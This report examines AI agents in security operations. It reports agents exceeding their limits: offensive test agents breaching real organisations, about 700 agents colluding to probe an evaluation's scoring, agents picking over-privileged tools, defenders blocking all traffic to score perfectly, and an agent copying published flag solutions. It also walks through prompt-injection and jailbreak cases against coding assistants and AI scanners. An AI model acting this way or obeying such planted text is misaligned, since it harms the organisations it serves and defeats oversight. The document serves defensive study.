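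In its "guided" setting, the attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chose targets more randomly and compromised more machines. The table shows average costs with simulated staff using the network, so lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
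|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with alert errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the guided attacker, every agent did more harm than it prevented. The best one prevented 1,228 points of harm from the attack but caused 4,157 points of disruption. Using it would have been worthwhile only if an organisation weighed a compromised machine about 3.4 times as heavily as this scoring did. Against the exploratory attacker, the same agent reduced total harm by 21% compared with doing nothing, while the human defenders reduced it by 74%.

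The human defenders allowed more damage from the guided attacker than any of the agents did, but they caused far less disruption. Only three people faced that attacker and two faced the other, so the human figures are rough. Even the people did no better against the guided attacker than doing nothing, which shows how much the results depend on the weight an organisation gives to lost service.

Much of the agents' difficulty came from ordinary staff activity. The simulated staff sent emails, opened files and connected to other machines, and some of this set off false alarms. Against the guided attacker, the best agent caused 4,157 in disruption when staff were working and 1,541 when there were no staff. It had trained with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each type of attack step, but the rate on the staffed network was 3.3%. Testing an agent on a network without users can therefore make it look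 much safer than it is.

Attack costs against the guided attacker rose for two of the agents when staff were present. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the agents dealt with false alarms.

### Perfect defence with every server unreachable

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested language-model defenders that could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace passwords and isolate machines. The defenders acted on working systems, but the researchers scored only how much the attacker captured, not whether legitimate services kept running.

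On a test network of 30 machines, an attacker facing no defence captured 20 of 30 flags, which are hidden markers that prove access. A single defending agent with administrator access to every machine reduced this to zero, as did 30 agents with one machine each. In both cases, the agents set the machines' firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. The defence scored 100%, although the same response on a company's network would have caused an outage.

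When a defender protected only one machine on the 30-machine network, the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags, or 60–70%. This is higher than the abstract's figures, which put the attacker's success against defenders at between 0 and 55%. One of these single-machine defenders locked itself out by blocking all traffic to its machine before adding the exceptions it needed.

In a more realistic test on a company network, a small model called alias2-mini made a similar mistake. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the same role, but it failed to replace passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. With Opus defending, the number of compromised machines fell by 45%. Defenders in the company network tests had a 30-minute head start, so the results partly measure preparation and are weak evidence of how well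 an agent responds to a surprise.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Security software crashed many working machines in July 2024, with no AI agent or attacker involved. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to the Windows version of its Falcon sensor, the program that watches each machine for attacks. The sensor runs in the core of the operating system, so its failure crashed the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

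CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing every time they started, before they could fetch the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, which took days in some organisations.

CrowdStrike's review found that its checking software had wrongly passed the file. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the sensor, but this did not protect them because CrowdStrike sent configuration files separately. The company later promised to release such files in stages.

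The outage shows how privileged access and simultaneous distribution can let one mistake cause widespread damage. In Canale's trial, each mistaken isolation affected one account or machine. An agent that can change the firewall on every machine at once, like the central defender on the 30-machine network, could cause harm on a scale closer to that of the faulty update. However, one company's agent would normally affect only that company, whereas CrowdStrike's file went to customers around the world.

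### Testing agents that reached real systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed in 2026 that AI agents doing security tests had reached real systems outside the test. The incidents show that an agent can exceed its assignment without an outsider planting instructions in its data. They are not evidence of how often a defensive agent would do so, because these were offensive agents, whose operators had asked them to find and exploit weaknesses.

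In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

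Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches happened during evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured, some of which took place as early as April. In one case, a model's malicious software ran on 15 systems.

In a milder case, an attacking agent tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags in a practice network, but it had looked up published solutions on the internet. The researchers could verify only 14 of the flags as the agent's own work.

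The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this behaviour in a full simulation, and The Next Web reported the results in September 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safety filters switched off, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the version that customers use.

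A defensive agent has a different goal, but its work can also lead it beyond its own network. Investigators often trace an intruder's connections to a supplier's server or to someone else's machine that the intruder has hijacked. An agent that can run commands and has a working credential for such a machine could try to fix the problem there, even if its operator has no right to change it.

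## Attacks and demonstrations on real tools

VentureBeat reported in an April 2026 headline that adversaries had hijacked AI security tools at more than 90 organisations, but that number comes from an attack on software developers, and the tools involved were not security tools. They were not read-only either, although OODA Loop wrote in its brief of the story that all of them could read data and none could rewrite a firewall rule. If both reports were accurate, attackers would already have taken over defensive AI on a large scale, and only its limited permissions would have contained the damage.

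### Where the number 90 comes from

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) briefly describes an attack from August 2025. Attackers uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a popular program for building software, to npm, the public library where JavaScript developers share code. The malicious code used AI tools it found on the victim's machine, such as the command-line versions of Claude and Gemini. CrowdStrike says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running this code.

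By that wording, a customer counts towards the 90 even if the affected machine had no AI tool on it or the tool refused to help. The tools are coding assistants, which developers use to write and run software, and the passage doesn't describe them as security tools.

The claim grew as it was repeated. In its press release for the report, CrowdStrike (2026) described attackers "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations", which recasts customers who ran the code as customers whose AI tools received the prompts. The headline of OODA Loop's brief then added the word "security". The brief's text still calls them "legitimate AI tools", but compares them with the autonomous SOC agents now on sale, so a reader would naturally take them for an earlier generation of the same thing.

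### What the Nx packages did

OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces Nx's own security advisory about the attack. On 21 August 2025, the Nx team added an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes. A programming mistake let the check run part of a title as a command, so a stranger could run commands on Nx's build system by proposing a change. The flaw resembles prompt injection because software treated an outsider's text as an instruction, but it did not involve a language model.

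Someone pointed out the flaw publicly that evening. The team removed the check from the main branch the next day, but older branches still contained it. On 24 August, an attacker used one of those branches to steal Nx's npm publishing token.

In *S1ngularity*, Nx's review of the incident, Strumpflohner (2025) blames the theft partly on an old default setting that gave the project's automated jobs permission to write as well as read. GitHub had changed this default to read-only in February 2023, but only for new projects.

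The attacker published the first malicious version on the evening of 26 August, and npm removed the affected versions of the main package a little over four hours later. According to Strumpflohner, Nx is normally installed about six million times a week. Some victims had never chosen to use Nx. An extension for a popular code editor installed the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor could install the malicious code.

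Once installed, the malicious code used ordinary commands to collect GitHub and npm tokens and other secrets stored on the machine. It also looked for three AI assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q), started any it found, and told them to search the disk for certain kinds of file and record the files' locations. The code then uploaded what it had gathered to a public page under the victim's GitHub account.

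The attacker's program was already running on the machine with the developer's permissions and gave the assistant instructions directly, as the developer would, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. The program could also have searched the disk without any AI. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that using the assistant gave the attacker some flexibility and perhaps a better chance of avoiding detection, but also added ways for the attack to fail.

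An intruder who reached an analyst's computer could use the same method to start the analyst's own AI tools, and wouldn't need to hide anything in a log. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects AI systems to become both targets and tools for attackers already on the network, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

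### Whether the tools could only read

These tools could do more than read data. According to Kurmi (2025), the malicious code in *s1ngularity* started each assistant with an option that switched off the permission checks that normally make it ask before acting. The task also required the assistant to write a file.

A coding assistant running like this can do much of what its user can do from the command line. If a developer's saved credentials allow changes to the company's cloud firewall, the assistant could make those changes too. The attacker asked only for a list of files, which limited the damage from this step more than the tools' permissions did.

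The attack made one destructive change to victims' machines, using ordinary code to add a shutdown command to files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. According to Nx's advisory, the command would ask for the user's password and turn the machine off if the user typed it.

### How often the AI step worked

Wiz collected leaked data from more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets became public. About half of the victims had at least one AI assistant, most often Claude.

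Even when a machine had an assistant installed, the attacker often got nothing useful from it. Some assistants had no credit left or no working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the time. Nearly a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because Gemini could by default reach only files in its working folder. In many other cases, the assistant searched only the folder that held Nx and returned 14 or 15 files of no value.

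Wiz found that the AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases. The 250 successful cases affected 225 users and yielded more than 20,000 files, but fewer than 100 different working secrets. Over 2,000 verified secrets leaked in this phase of the attack, so the attacker got roughly 95% or more of them without help from AI. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, although OODA Loop's brief lists cryptocurrency among the things stolen.

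GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) gives lower figures than Wiz's. GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked secrets, found an AI assistant on 33% of compromised systems. The code targeted an assistant on 366 systems, but only 95 assistants (26%) wrote the requested list. If Wiz's 250 cases came from its whole sample of more than 1,000, the step worked on up to about half of the machines with an assistant, nearly twice GitGuardian's rate. The two companies analysed different samples, and Wiz counted leaked files while GitGuardian counted written lists. Both found that the step failed more often than it worked.

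These rates allow a rough estimate for CrowdStrike's 90 customers. If each had one affected machine and those machines resembled Wiz's sample, about 45 customers would have had an AI assistant on the machine and fewer than 23 would have lost files through it. Customers with several affected machines would have been more likely to lose files. The totals across all victims were higher, because CrowdStrike counted only its own customers.

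The attacker changed the instructions between versions. Wiz published three of the wordings, the last of which appeared about two hours after the first. In the first, the attacker asked for cryptocurrency wallets and keys. In the second, the attacker told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The third dropped that claim and asked for ordinary configuration files. According to Wiz, the mention of a security test led to refusals. The results were appearing on public pages throughout, so the attacker could have been adjusting the wording based on what worked.

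Most of the later damage came from the stolen tokens. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub removed the pages exposing them. Attackers used such tokens to make private code from at least 480 accounts public. Wiz counted over 6,700 exposed repositories (project folders), while GitGuardian counted 10,767. An AI assistant's refusal to list files did not prevent this, because the attacker had taken the tokens by other means.

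### Attacks aimed at defensive tools

CrowdStrike's report describes an attack on a defensive AI tool, but this gets much less attention than the Nx passage. In one reported case, attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse the AI system that sorted incoming mail, so that the email would be more likely to reach its target. This was an indirect prompt injection aimed at suppression.

CrowdStrike doesn't name the product or say whether the email got through. It says that such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale". They could still work occasionally, which may be enough for someone who sends thousands of emails and needs one person to open an attachment. The case is good evidence that criminals have thought of the attack, but it barely shows how well the attack works.

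The other known attempts come from a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several of the group's intrusions in March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which summarises Mandiant's findings, the group stole credentials for AI services and companies' own AI data. Its techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners that use language models.

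Google described the attempts on scanners in more detail in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, some of the group's malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. Google thinks the text was probably meant to make a scanner's language model refuse to examine the file, including the malicious code below the text. SecurityBrief US reports that the text was in comments, which the computer ignores when it runs a program. CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it* describes the material as weapon schematics instead of requests.

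This attack works if the model follows its own safety rules and declines the task. Unlike with the false approvals and fake maintenance notes in the earlier experiments, the attacker doesn't have to convince the model that the code is harmless. Models sometimes decline security work even without such a trick, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SecRespond.

Like an unanswered alert, a refusal helps the attacker only if the software around the model treats it as a clean result. A traditional keyword rule would easily catch the text, because a web program has no good reason to mention nuclear weapons in its comments. These cases count as attempts because SiliconANGLE's wording, "likely intended", describes a purpose and not a result.

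UNC6780 has also used coding assistants to run its code. SecurityBrief US describes malicious configuration files meant to make assistants run the group's scripts. In other cases, the group hid files in AI tools' folders, where SiliconANGLE says they look like ordinary clutter. The group neither attacked nor used the assistants themselves in those cases.

### Compromise through the software supply

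An attacker who can alter an AI tool before the customer installs it doesn't have to get planted text past the tool's defences. In July 2025, someone did this to the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's AI assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. They inserted instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon distributed the altered version as an official update. Kurmi places the case in the same trend as the Nx case.

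Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that the code changed no customer's systems. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had made the code defective on purpose, as a warning. In both accounts, Amazon's release process failed to catch the malicious code, and a defect in that code protected customers. The attack was designed to do its damage through the AI assistant it had compromised.

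Trivy, a free scanner maintained by Aqua Security, looks for known flaws in software and doesn't depend on a language model. In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a badly configured automated job in Trivy's GitHub repository, much as the Nx attacker had done, and stole a token that could change the project. The attacker deleted published releases and uploaded a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension to a public marketplace. The target was the project, but the attack also used AI as a means, because the extension tried to use AI coding assistants on the developer's machine. The account that carried out the attack claimed to be an autonomous AI agent.

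Aqua replaced its credentials after this attack but did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. In March, attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, along with altered components that run it on build systems. These stole secrets from the systems that ran them, without needing AI. Help Net Security attributes a series of repository compromises that month to TeamPCP, including one connected with LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to different AI models.

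The March attack shows how a security tool can do harm without making a wrong judgement. Many companies run the Trivy scanner automatically on build systems, where malicious code in it could read the keys used to publish software. A code-review agent that runs in the same place exposes the same keys, however well its model resists planted text.

Connectors between agents and other services carry a similar risk. CrowdStrike describes postmark-mcp, a malicious connector from the third quarter of 2025 that imitated a legitimate one for the email service Postmark. Like the real connector, it let AI agents send email and read statistics, but it also forwarded users' emails to the attacker, so an agent could follow its instructions exactly and still leak every message. Help Net Security reports that in February 2026 the malware-checking service VirusTotal found the same approach in add-ons for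 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The add-ons looked like ordinary automation packages but contained backdoors and programs for stealing data.

Attackers have also used ordinary flaws in software for building agents. From April 2025, several groups exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for designing AI agents with little programming. The flaw let them run their own code on the platform without having to manipulate a model. CrowdStrike reports that they stole credentials and installed malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

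Most of these attacks relied on stolen tokens, fake packages or unpatched software. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) similarly says that the most pressing problems in the wider field are rarely new attacks specific to AI. That may change as more companies give agents permission to act. For now, a company that protected its security agent only against prompt injection would leave it open to the methods attackers have used most successfully.

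### Demonstrations on working tools

Ghostjacking, an attack that Tenet Security published in August 2026, goes further than the known attacks on defensive tools. Cloudflare, a service that protects websites, blocks a malicious request and records what it blocked. An AI agent later reads the record and follows the attacker's instructions in it.

Blocking the request gives no protection, because the block creates the record. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack can end in a "full domain takeover". Tenet presents it as a development of what it calls Agentjacking, in which an attacker tricks a coding agent into running code on a developer's machine. The research also covered Datadog, which companies use to monitor their systems, and Sentry, which collects error reports from applications.

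Tenet's figures on possible exposure count users of the services: 42% of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare, 48% use Datadog, and four million developers use Sentry. A company is exposed to a takeover only if it also has an agent that reads the records and holds credentials that can change something important. The figures don't measure how many companies have such an agent.

*Friendly Fire*, published by the AI Now Institute in July 2026, showed code-review agents from two vendors running hostile code during a security review. Reviewers have reason to run code because doing so often reveals faults that are hard to see by reading it. But a company asks for a security review partly because it doesn't yet trust the code, so an agent that runs it on an ordinary machine takes the risk that the review was supposed to assess.

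The harm this could do depends mainly on where the agent runs. On an isolated machine with no secrets and no network access, hostile code has little to steal and nowhere to send it. On a developer's laptop, it could look for the same kinds of tokens that the Nx packages took. Two products are enough to show that the failure can happen in real tools, but too few to show how common it is.

Mandiant's testers attacked an AI assistant that a company used internally to manage its code repositories and build systems. They told the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to that repository. Help Net Security's summary does not name the model or the vendor.

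The company's network rules allowed this because GitHub was an approved destination, and they evidently did not distinguish the company's own GitHub account from somebody else's. As with Park's support agent, the risk came from combining access to private data with a way to send it out.

The testers seem to have spoken to the assistant directly, so this was not an indirect prompt injection. An attacker would have needed some way to talk to it, such as an employee's account. The story about a security test worked here, although the same story made assistants refuse in the Nx attack. The assistants and tasks were different, and copying code between repositories is normal work for this assistant, while searching a disk for secrets looks suspicious whoever asks.

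Google Cloud reports that in another Mandiant test, testers gained unauthorised access to cloud resources by asking a chatbot to summarise an application log. This test is closer to what SOC assistants do every day. The testers exploited server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker cannot reach directly. The request looks legitimate because it comes from inside the network.

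Google Cloud treats this as an old kind of software flaw that does more damage in an AI system. Summarising a log requires no write access, so a team that classed this chatbot as read-only would have missed the risk unless it also checked which systems the chatbot's server could contact.

### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed harm

The table separates the main cases by what is known about the outcome.

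| Case | What part AI played | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Coding assistants were one means of finding files | Confirmed harm, mostly from secrets stolen by ordinary code |
| Fake Postmark connector, 2025 | Agents relied on the malicious connector | Confirmed harm, as the connector forwarded users' emails |
| Trivy, February and March 2026 | A means in February, no part in the March release | Confirmed harm to the project and then to its users |
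| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | The product under attack and the intended means | Reached customers, but Amazon reports no damage |
| Phishing email with hidden text | AI email triage was the target | Attempt |
| UNC6780's weapons text, 2026 | AI security scanners were the target | Attempt |
| *Friendly Fire*, July 2026 | Code-review agents were the target | Demonstration |
| Ghostjacking, August 2026 | Agents that read security records were the target | Demonstration |
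| Mandiant's repository assistant | The assistant was the target | Demonstration |

No attacker in these cases took over a company's defensive agent and used it to change a working firewall, account or machine. The cases with confirmed harm involved coding assistants, a connector and a conventional scanner, while the attacks on defensive AI were attempts or demonstrations. Despite its headline, OODA Loop's brief also says that attackers had not yet exploited agents with write access in production at scale.

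The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. Agents that can change firewalls and accounts are new, so attackers have had little time and few targets. A hijack could also go unnoticed, because the agent's changes would look like routine work. Victims can miss even obvious attacks. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of it, although their secrets had been on public web pages.

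## Permissions and design rules for agents that can make changes

An organisation that lets an agent change its systems cannot count on the model to refuse every planted instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who revised their text until something worked. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Human testers did better still, with a bypass rate of 100% according to a sponsored article by the security company Sophos in SC Media.

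The 12 defences included repeating the operator's instructions after the untrusted text and marking that text as data. Both methods helped considerably in NetInjectBench, but only against attacks prepared in advance, and they would probably do much worse against an attacker who adapts.

Unlike most intruders, these attackers could see how each attempt went and try again many times. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a single line in a log would work. It still justifies designing the agent's permissions on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes.

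### Properties that limit the damage

Software outside the model should decide what the agent may do. If the only limit is a sentence in the prompt, an attacker can remove it by persuading the model to ignore that sentence. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They apply the same rule to reading data, so when an agent searches on someone's behalf, the search software should pass the model only the records that person is allowed to see.

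Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its task requires, which limits what a hijacked or mistaken agent can break. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber agencies in five countries, describes an agent that installs updates and can write anywhere on the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. An agent that could write only to the folders that updates use would have installed the patch but been unable to delete the logs.

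If an agent reads hostile text and also holds a write credential, an attacker can use the text to try to make the agent misuse the credential. The joint guidance recommends splitting the work between "reader" and "actuator" roles. In a SOC, the reader could study the alert and send the actuator a short structured request, such as "isolate" and a device number. The actuator would never see the log. This works only if the request cannot contain free text, since a planted instruction could otherwise reach the actuator.

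The agent also needs its own short-lived credentials. An agent that borrows an analyst's account gets all of the analyst's permissions, and the logs no longer show whether the agent or the analyst made a change. Long-lived keys are valuable to attackers, as the Nx and Trivy attacks showed. AWS describes how an agent can exchange its standing role for temporary credentials with narrower permissions, and use a different set for each tool.

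Keeping the key out of the agent's hands entirely is safer still. In a design that the SC Media article calls a sealed tool endpoint, the agent chooses a tool and fills in a few parameters, and a separate program holds the key and makes the network request. A simpler proxy that adds the key to whatever request the agent writes is weaker, because a hijacked agent could address a request to the attacker's server and the proxy would send the key there. The article reports finding no project that offers the complete sealed design.

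Some mistakes will get through, so it matters whether a team can undo them. An agent that acts by mistake does less lasting harm if it quarantines a file instead of deleting it, or suspends an account instead of removing it.

Limits on how quickly and widely an agent can act stop a single error from spreading the way CrowdStrike's faulty file did in 2024. Isolating one laptop by mistake does little harm, but an agent whose rules permit each isolation separately could isolate every laptop and cause an outage. Surapani and colleagues list how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

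An agent should not be able to alter or delete logs or backups. A hijacked agent that can edit its logs can erase evidence of the attack, and an agent that can delete backups can make a recoverable mistake permanent. The joint guidance says agents should have no write access to logs, so other software has to record what they do. Rittenhouse and Johnson add that backups should be unalterable and kept in storage that the agent's credentials can't open.

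### How a policy gate handles one request

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. A policy gate decides whether each tool call is authorised. If the response agent in the earlier laptop example asks to isolate laptop 204 for four hours because of alert 7731, the gate receives the request before the EDR software does.

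Surapani and colleagues list the kinds of information that such a decision needs. The table applies their list to this request.

| Field | In this request | Where the gate gets it | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The SOC response agent | The agent's credential | The agent is registered and the credential has not expired |
| Operation | Isolate a machine | The model's request | This agent has a rule that permits isolation |
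| Target | Laptop 204 | The model's request, compared with the device inventory | The device exists and is an ordinary laptop |
| Arguments | Four hours | The model's request | The duration is within the maximum |
| Scope | Alert 7731 | The case system | The alert is open and concerns this laptop |
| Context | Third isolation this hour | The gate's own clock and counter | The agent is within its hourly limit |
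| Provenance | A sensor record and an attacker's command | Labels added when the data was collected | The sensor's own fields identify the laptop |

If every check passes, the gate forwards the request and records it. If the inventory lists the target as a domain controller, the gate sends the request to a person. If the agent requests permission to switch off logging, the gate blocks the request because no rule permits it.

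The model would normally also give a reason for the request. The gate can save the reason for analysts but should not use it when deciding, so a convincing but false reason has no effect at this point.

Provenance, or where the information behind a request came from, is the hardest field to use in a SOC. A gate that refused every action prompted by untrusted text would leave the agent able to respond to almost nothing, because attackers write so much of the evidence. The narrower check in the table prevents planted text from redirecting the isolation to another machine. It doesn't help when an attacker with access to a machine runs something suspicious there to get it isolated.

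A gate should also deny by default, so a request fails unless a rule permits it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a working example for an insurance company. One rule permits every authenticated user to call any tool behind the gate. A second rule overrides the first and forbids ordinary policyholders from using a tool that summarises everyone's claims.

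The example shows how easily a team can lose the benefit of denying by default. The first rule is so broad that any tool the company adds later will be open to everyone until someone writes a rule forbidding it. A SOC would do better to permit tools one at a time, so that a new tool stays blocked until someone writes a rule allowing it.

A gate can only be as accurate as the records it checks. If the inventory lists a domain controller as a laptop, the gate will treat it as a laptop.

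### Agents that choose more access than they need

A company might give its agent both narrow and powerful tools and rely on it to use the powerful ones only when necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when nobody is attacking them.

The benchmark has 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools, three of which need few privileges. The other three have more authority, reach more data or make a longer-lasting change than the task requires, or they bypass a safety check. Two language models and human reviewers checked that each tool could do the whole task alone, so an agent never needed one of the more powerful tools.

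The simulator caused calls to the low-privilege tools to fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or give up. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an adequate low-privilege tool to try.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. The small open models Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B did it in 64.9% and 55.9% of cases, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10% overall, but on infrastructure tasks, which include security operations, GPT-5.2 reached 14.3% and Sonnet 7.1%.

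Most of GPT-5.2's lapses came after low-privilege tools had failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 cases, after one failure in 13 cases, and after two failures in 35. An attack on a company often causes errors and overloads services, so a SOC agent might choose its most powerful tools when an intruder is most likely to be present. An attacker might also cause the errors on purpose, although Yang and colleagues did not test that.

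The behaviour can be reasonable. An engineer who saw two tools fail in an emergency might also try a third that was sure to work, and the benchmark would count that against an agent. But the engineer would be accountable for deciding that the emergency justified it.

Ordinary safety training did not stop models from choosing over-privileged tools. The researchers trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's over-privileged choices fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Telling agents in the prompt to prefer low-privilege tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

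Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. A team can reduce the rate to zero for any tool the agent doesn't need by withholding that tool, which is a strong argument for least privilege even when no attacker is involved.

### Testing whether a permission is necessary

Least privilege is hard to apply when nobody knows which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones are needed by removing them one at a time. It studies the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker can alter these files to make an agent ask for access it shouldn't have.

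In their main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the project's instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine. Aletheia handles the file as follows:

1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions, which here are to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox (a restricted environment) with all three permissions.
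3. The agent starts again from the original project with one permission removed, and repeats this for each permission. It sees the same instructions every time.
4. Ordinary software tests check whether each run renamed the function correctly.

If the task succeeds both with and without a permission, and removing it actually reduced the agent's access, Aletheia marks the permission as unnecessary and flags the file. A file with *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, so this one takes four.

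Using GPT-5.5, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and 3 of 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Checking a harmless file took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

The choice of task probably made the malicious files easy to catch. Every run used the same renaming job, which required only permission to edit the code, so almost any other access was unnecessary. On a varied workload, the method could flag permissions that are useless for one job but essential for another. The malicious files also came from an earlier collection, so none of them targeted the model that translates the requests, even though that model has to read hostile text.

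Testing permissions one at a time can also mislead. If an agent has two editing tools and can do the job with either, each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but removing both would leave the agent unable to work. Shi and colleagues therefore don't claim that Aletheia finds the smallest workable set of permissions.

A security team could adapt the idea by replaying past incidents and removing one of the response agent's permissions each time. The results would depend heavily on which incidents the team chose. If they were all false alarms, the agent would appear not to need permission to isolate anything.

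### The Agents Rule of Two

Even the smallest useful set of permissions can be a dangerous combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an agent may have:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in any one session. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

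In Meta's example, a stranger's email tells an email assistant to collect private messages and forward them. The attack requires the assistant to read the stranger's email, see the private mailbox and send messages, so removing any one of these abilities stops the attack. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real mailboxes, or require the user to approve each message before it is sent.

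A SOC response agent needs all three properties because its job is to read text written by attackers, search sensitive logs and isolate machines. If it read only trusted text, it would miss the evidence of most attacks. Without access to internal logs, it couldn't tell an intrusion from normal work. If it couldn't change anything, it could only help with triage.

One way to try to satisfy the rule is to split the agent into a reader that can't change anything and an actuator that receives no hostile text. This limits the attacker to requests that the actuator accepts. But a hijacked reader can still choose which machine the actuator isolates, so the split needs a gate that checks those requests.

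The reader would also have to stop communicating externally, so it could not look up suspicious addresses with outside services. Meta suggests that an agent can safely change its combination of properties partway through a session. For instance, it could finish its internet research and then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal data. That works when all the outside lookups come first, but investigators often find a new address in the internal logs and need to look it up.

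Meta also says that the rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection and doesn't cover false information in an agent's answer. A triage assistant could therefore obey the rule and still label a real attack harmless. The rule is better at preventing leaks and unwanted changes than suppressed alerts.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent have all three properties but controls how hostile text can influence it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step.

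The first model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never receives the data that the program retrieves. The second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an address, but cannot call tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies a policy before each tool call.

Suppose an analyst asks such a system to find the address that a suspicious program contacted and check whether any other machine contacted it. The first model writes a program that fetches the record, has the second model extract the address, and then searches the logs for it. If the record contains an instruction to create an administrator account, the second model may be fooled, but it has no tool for creating accounts, and the program has no step that does so. The attacker could at most supply a false address, which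 would give the analyst the wrong search results.

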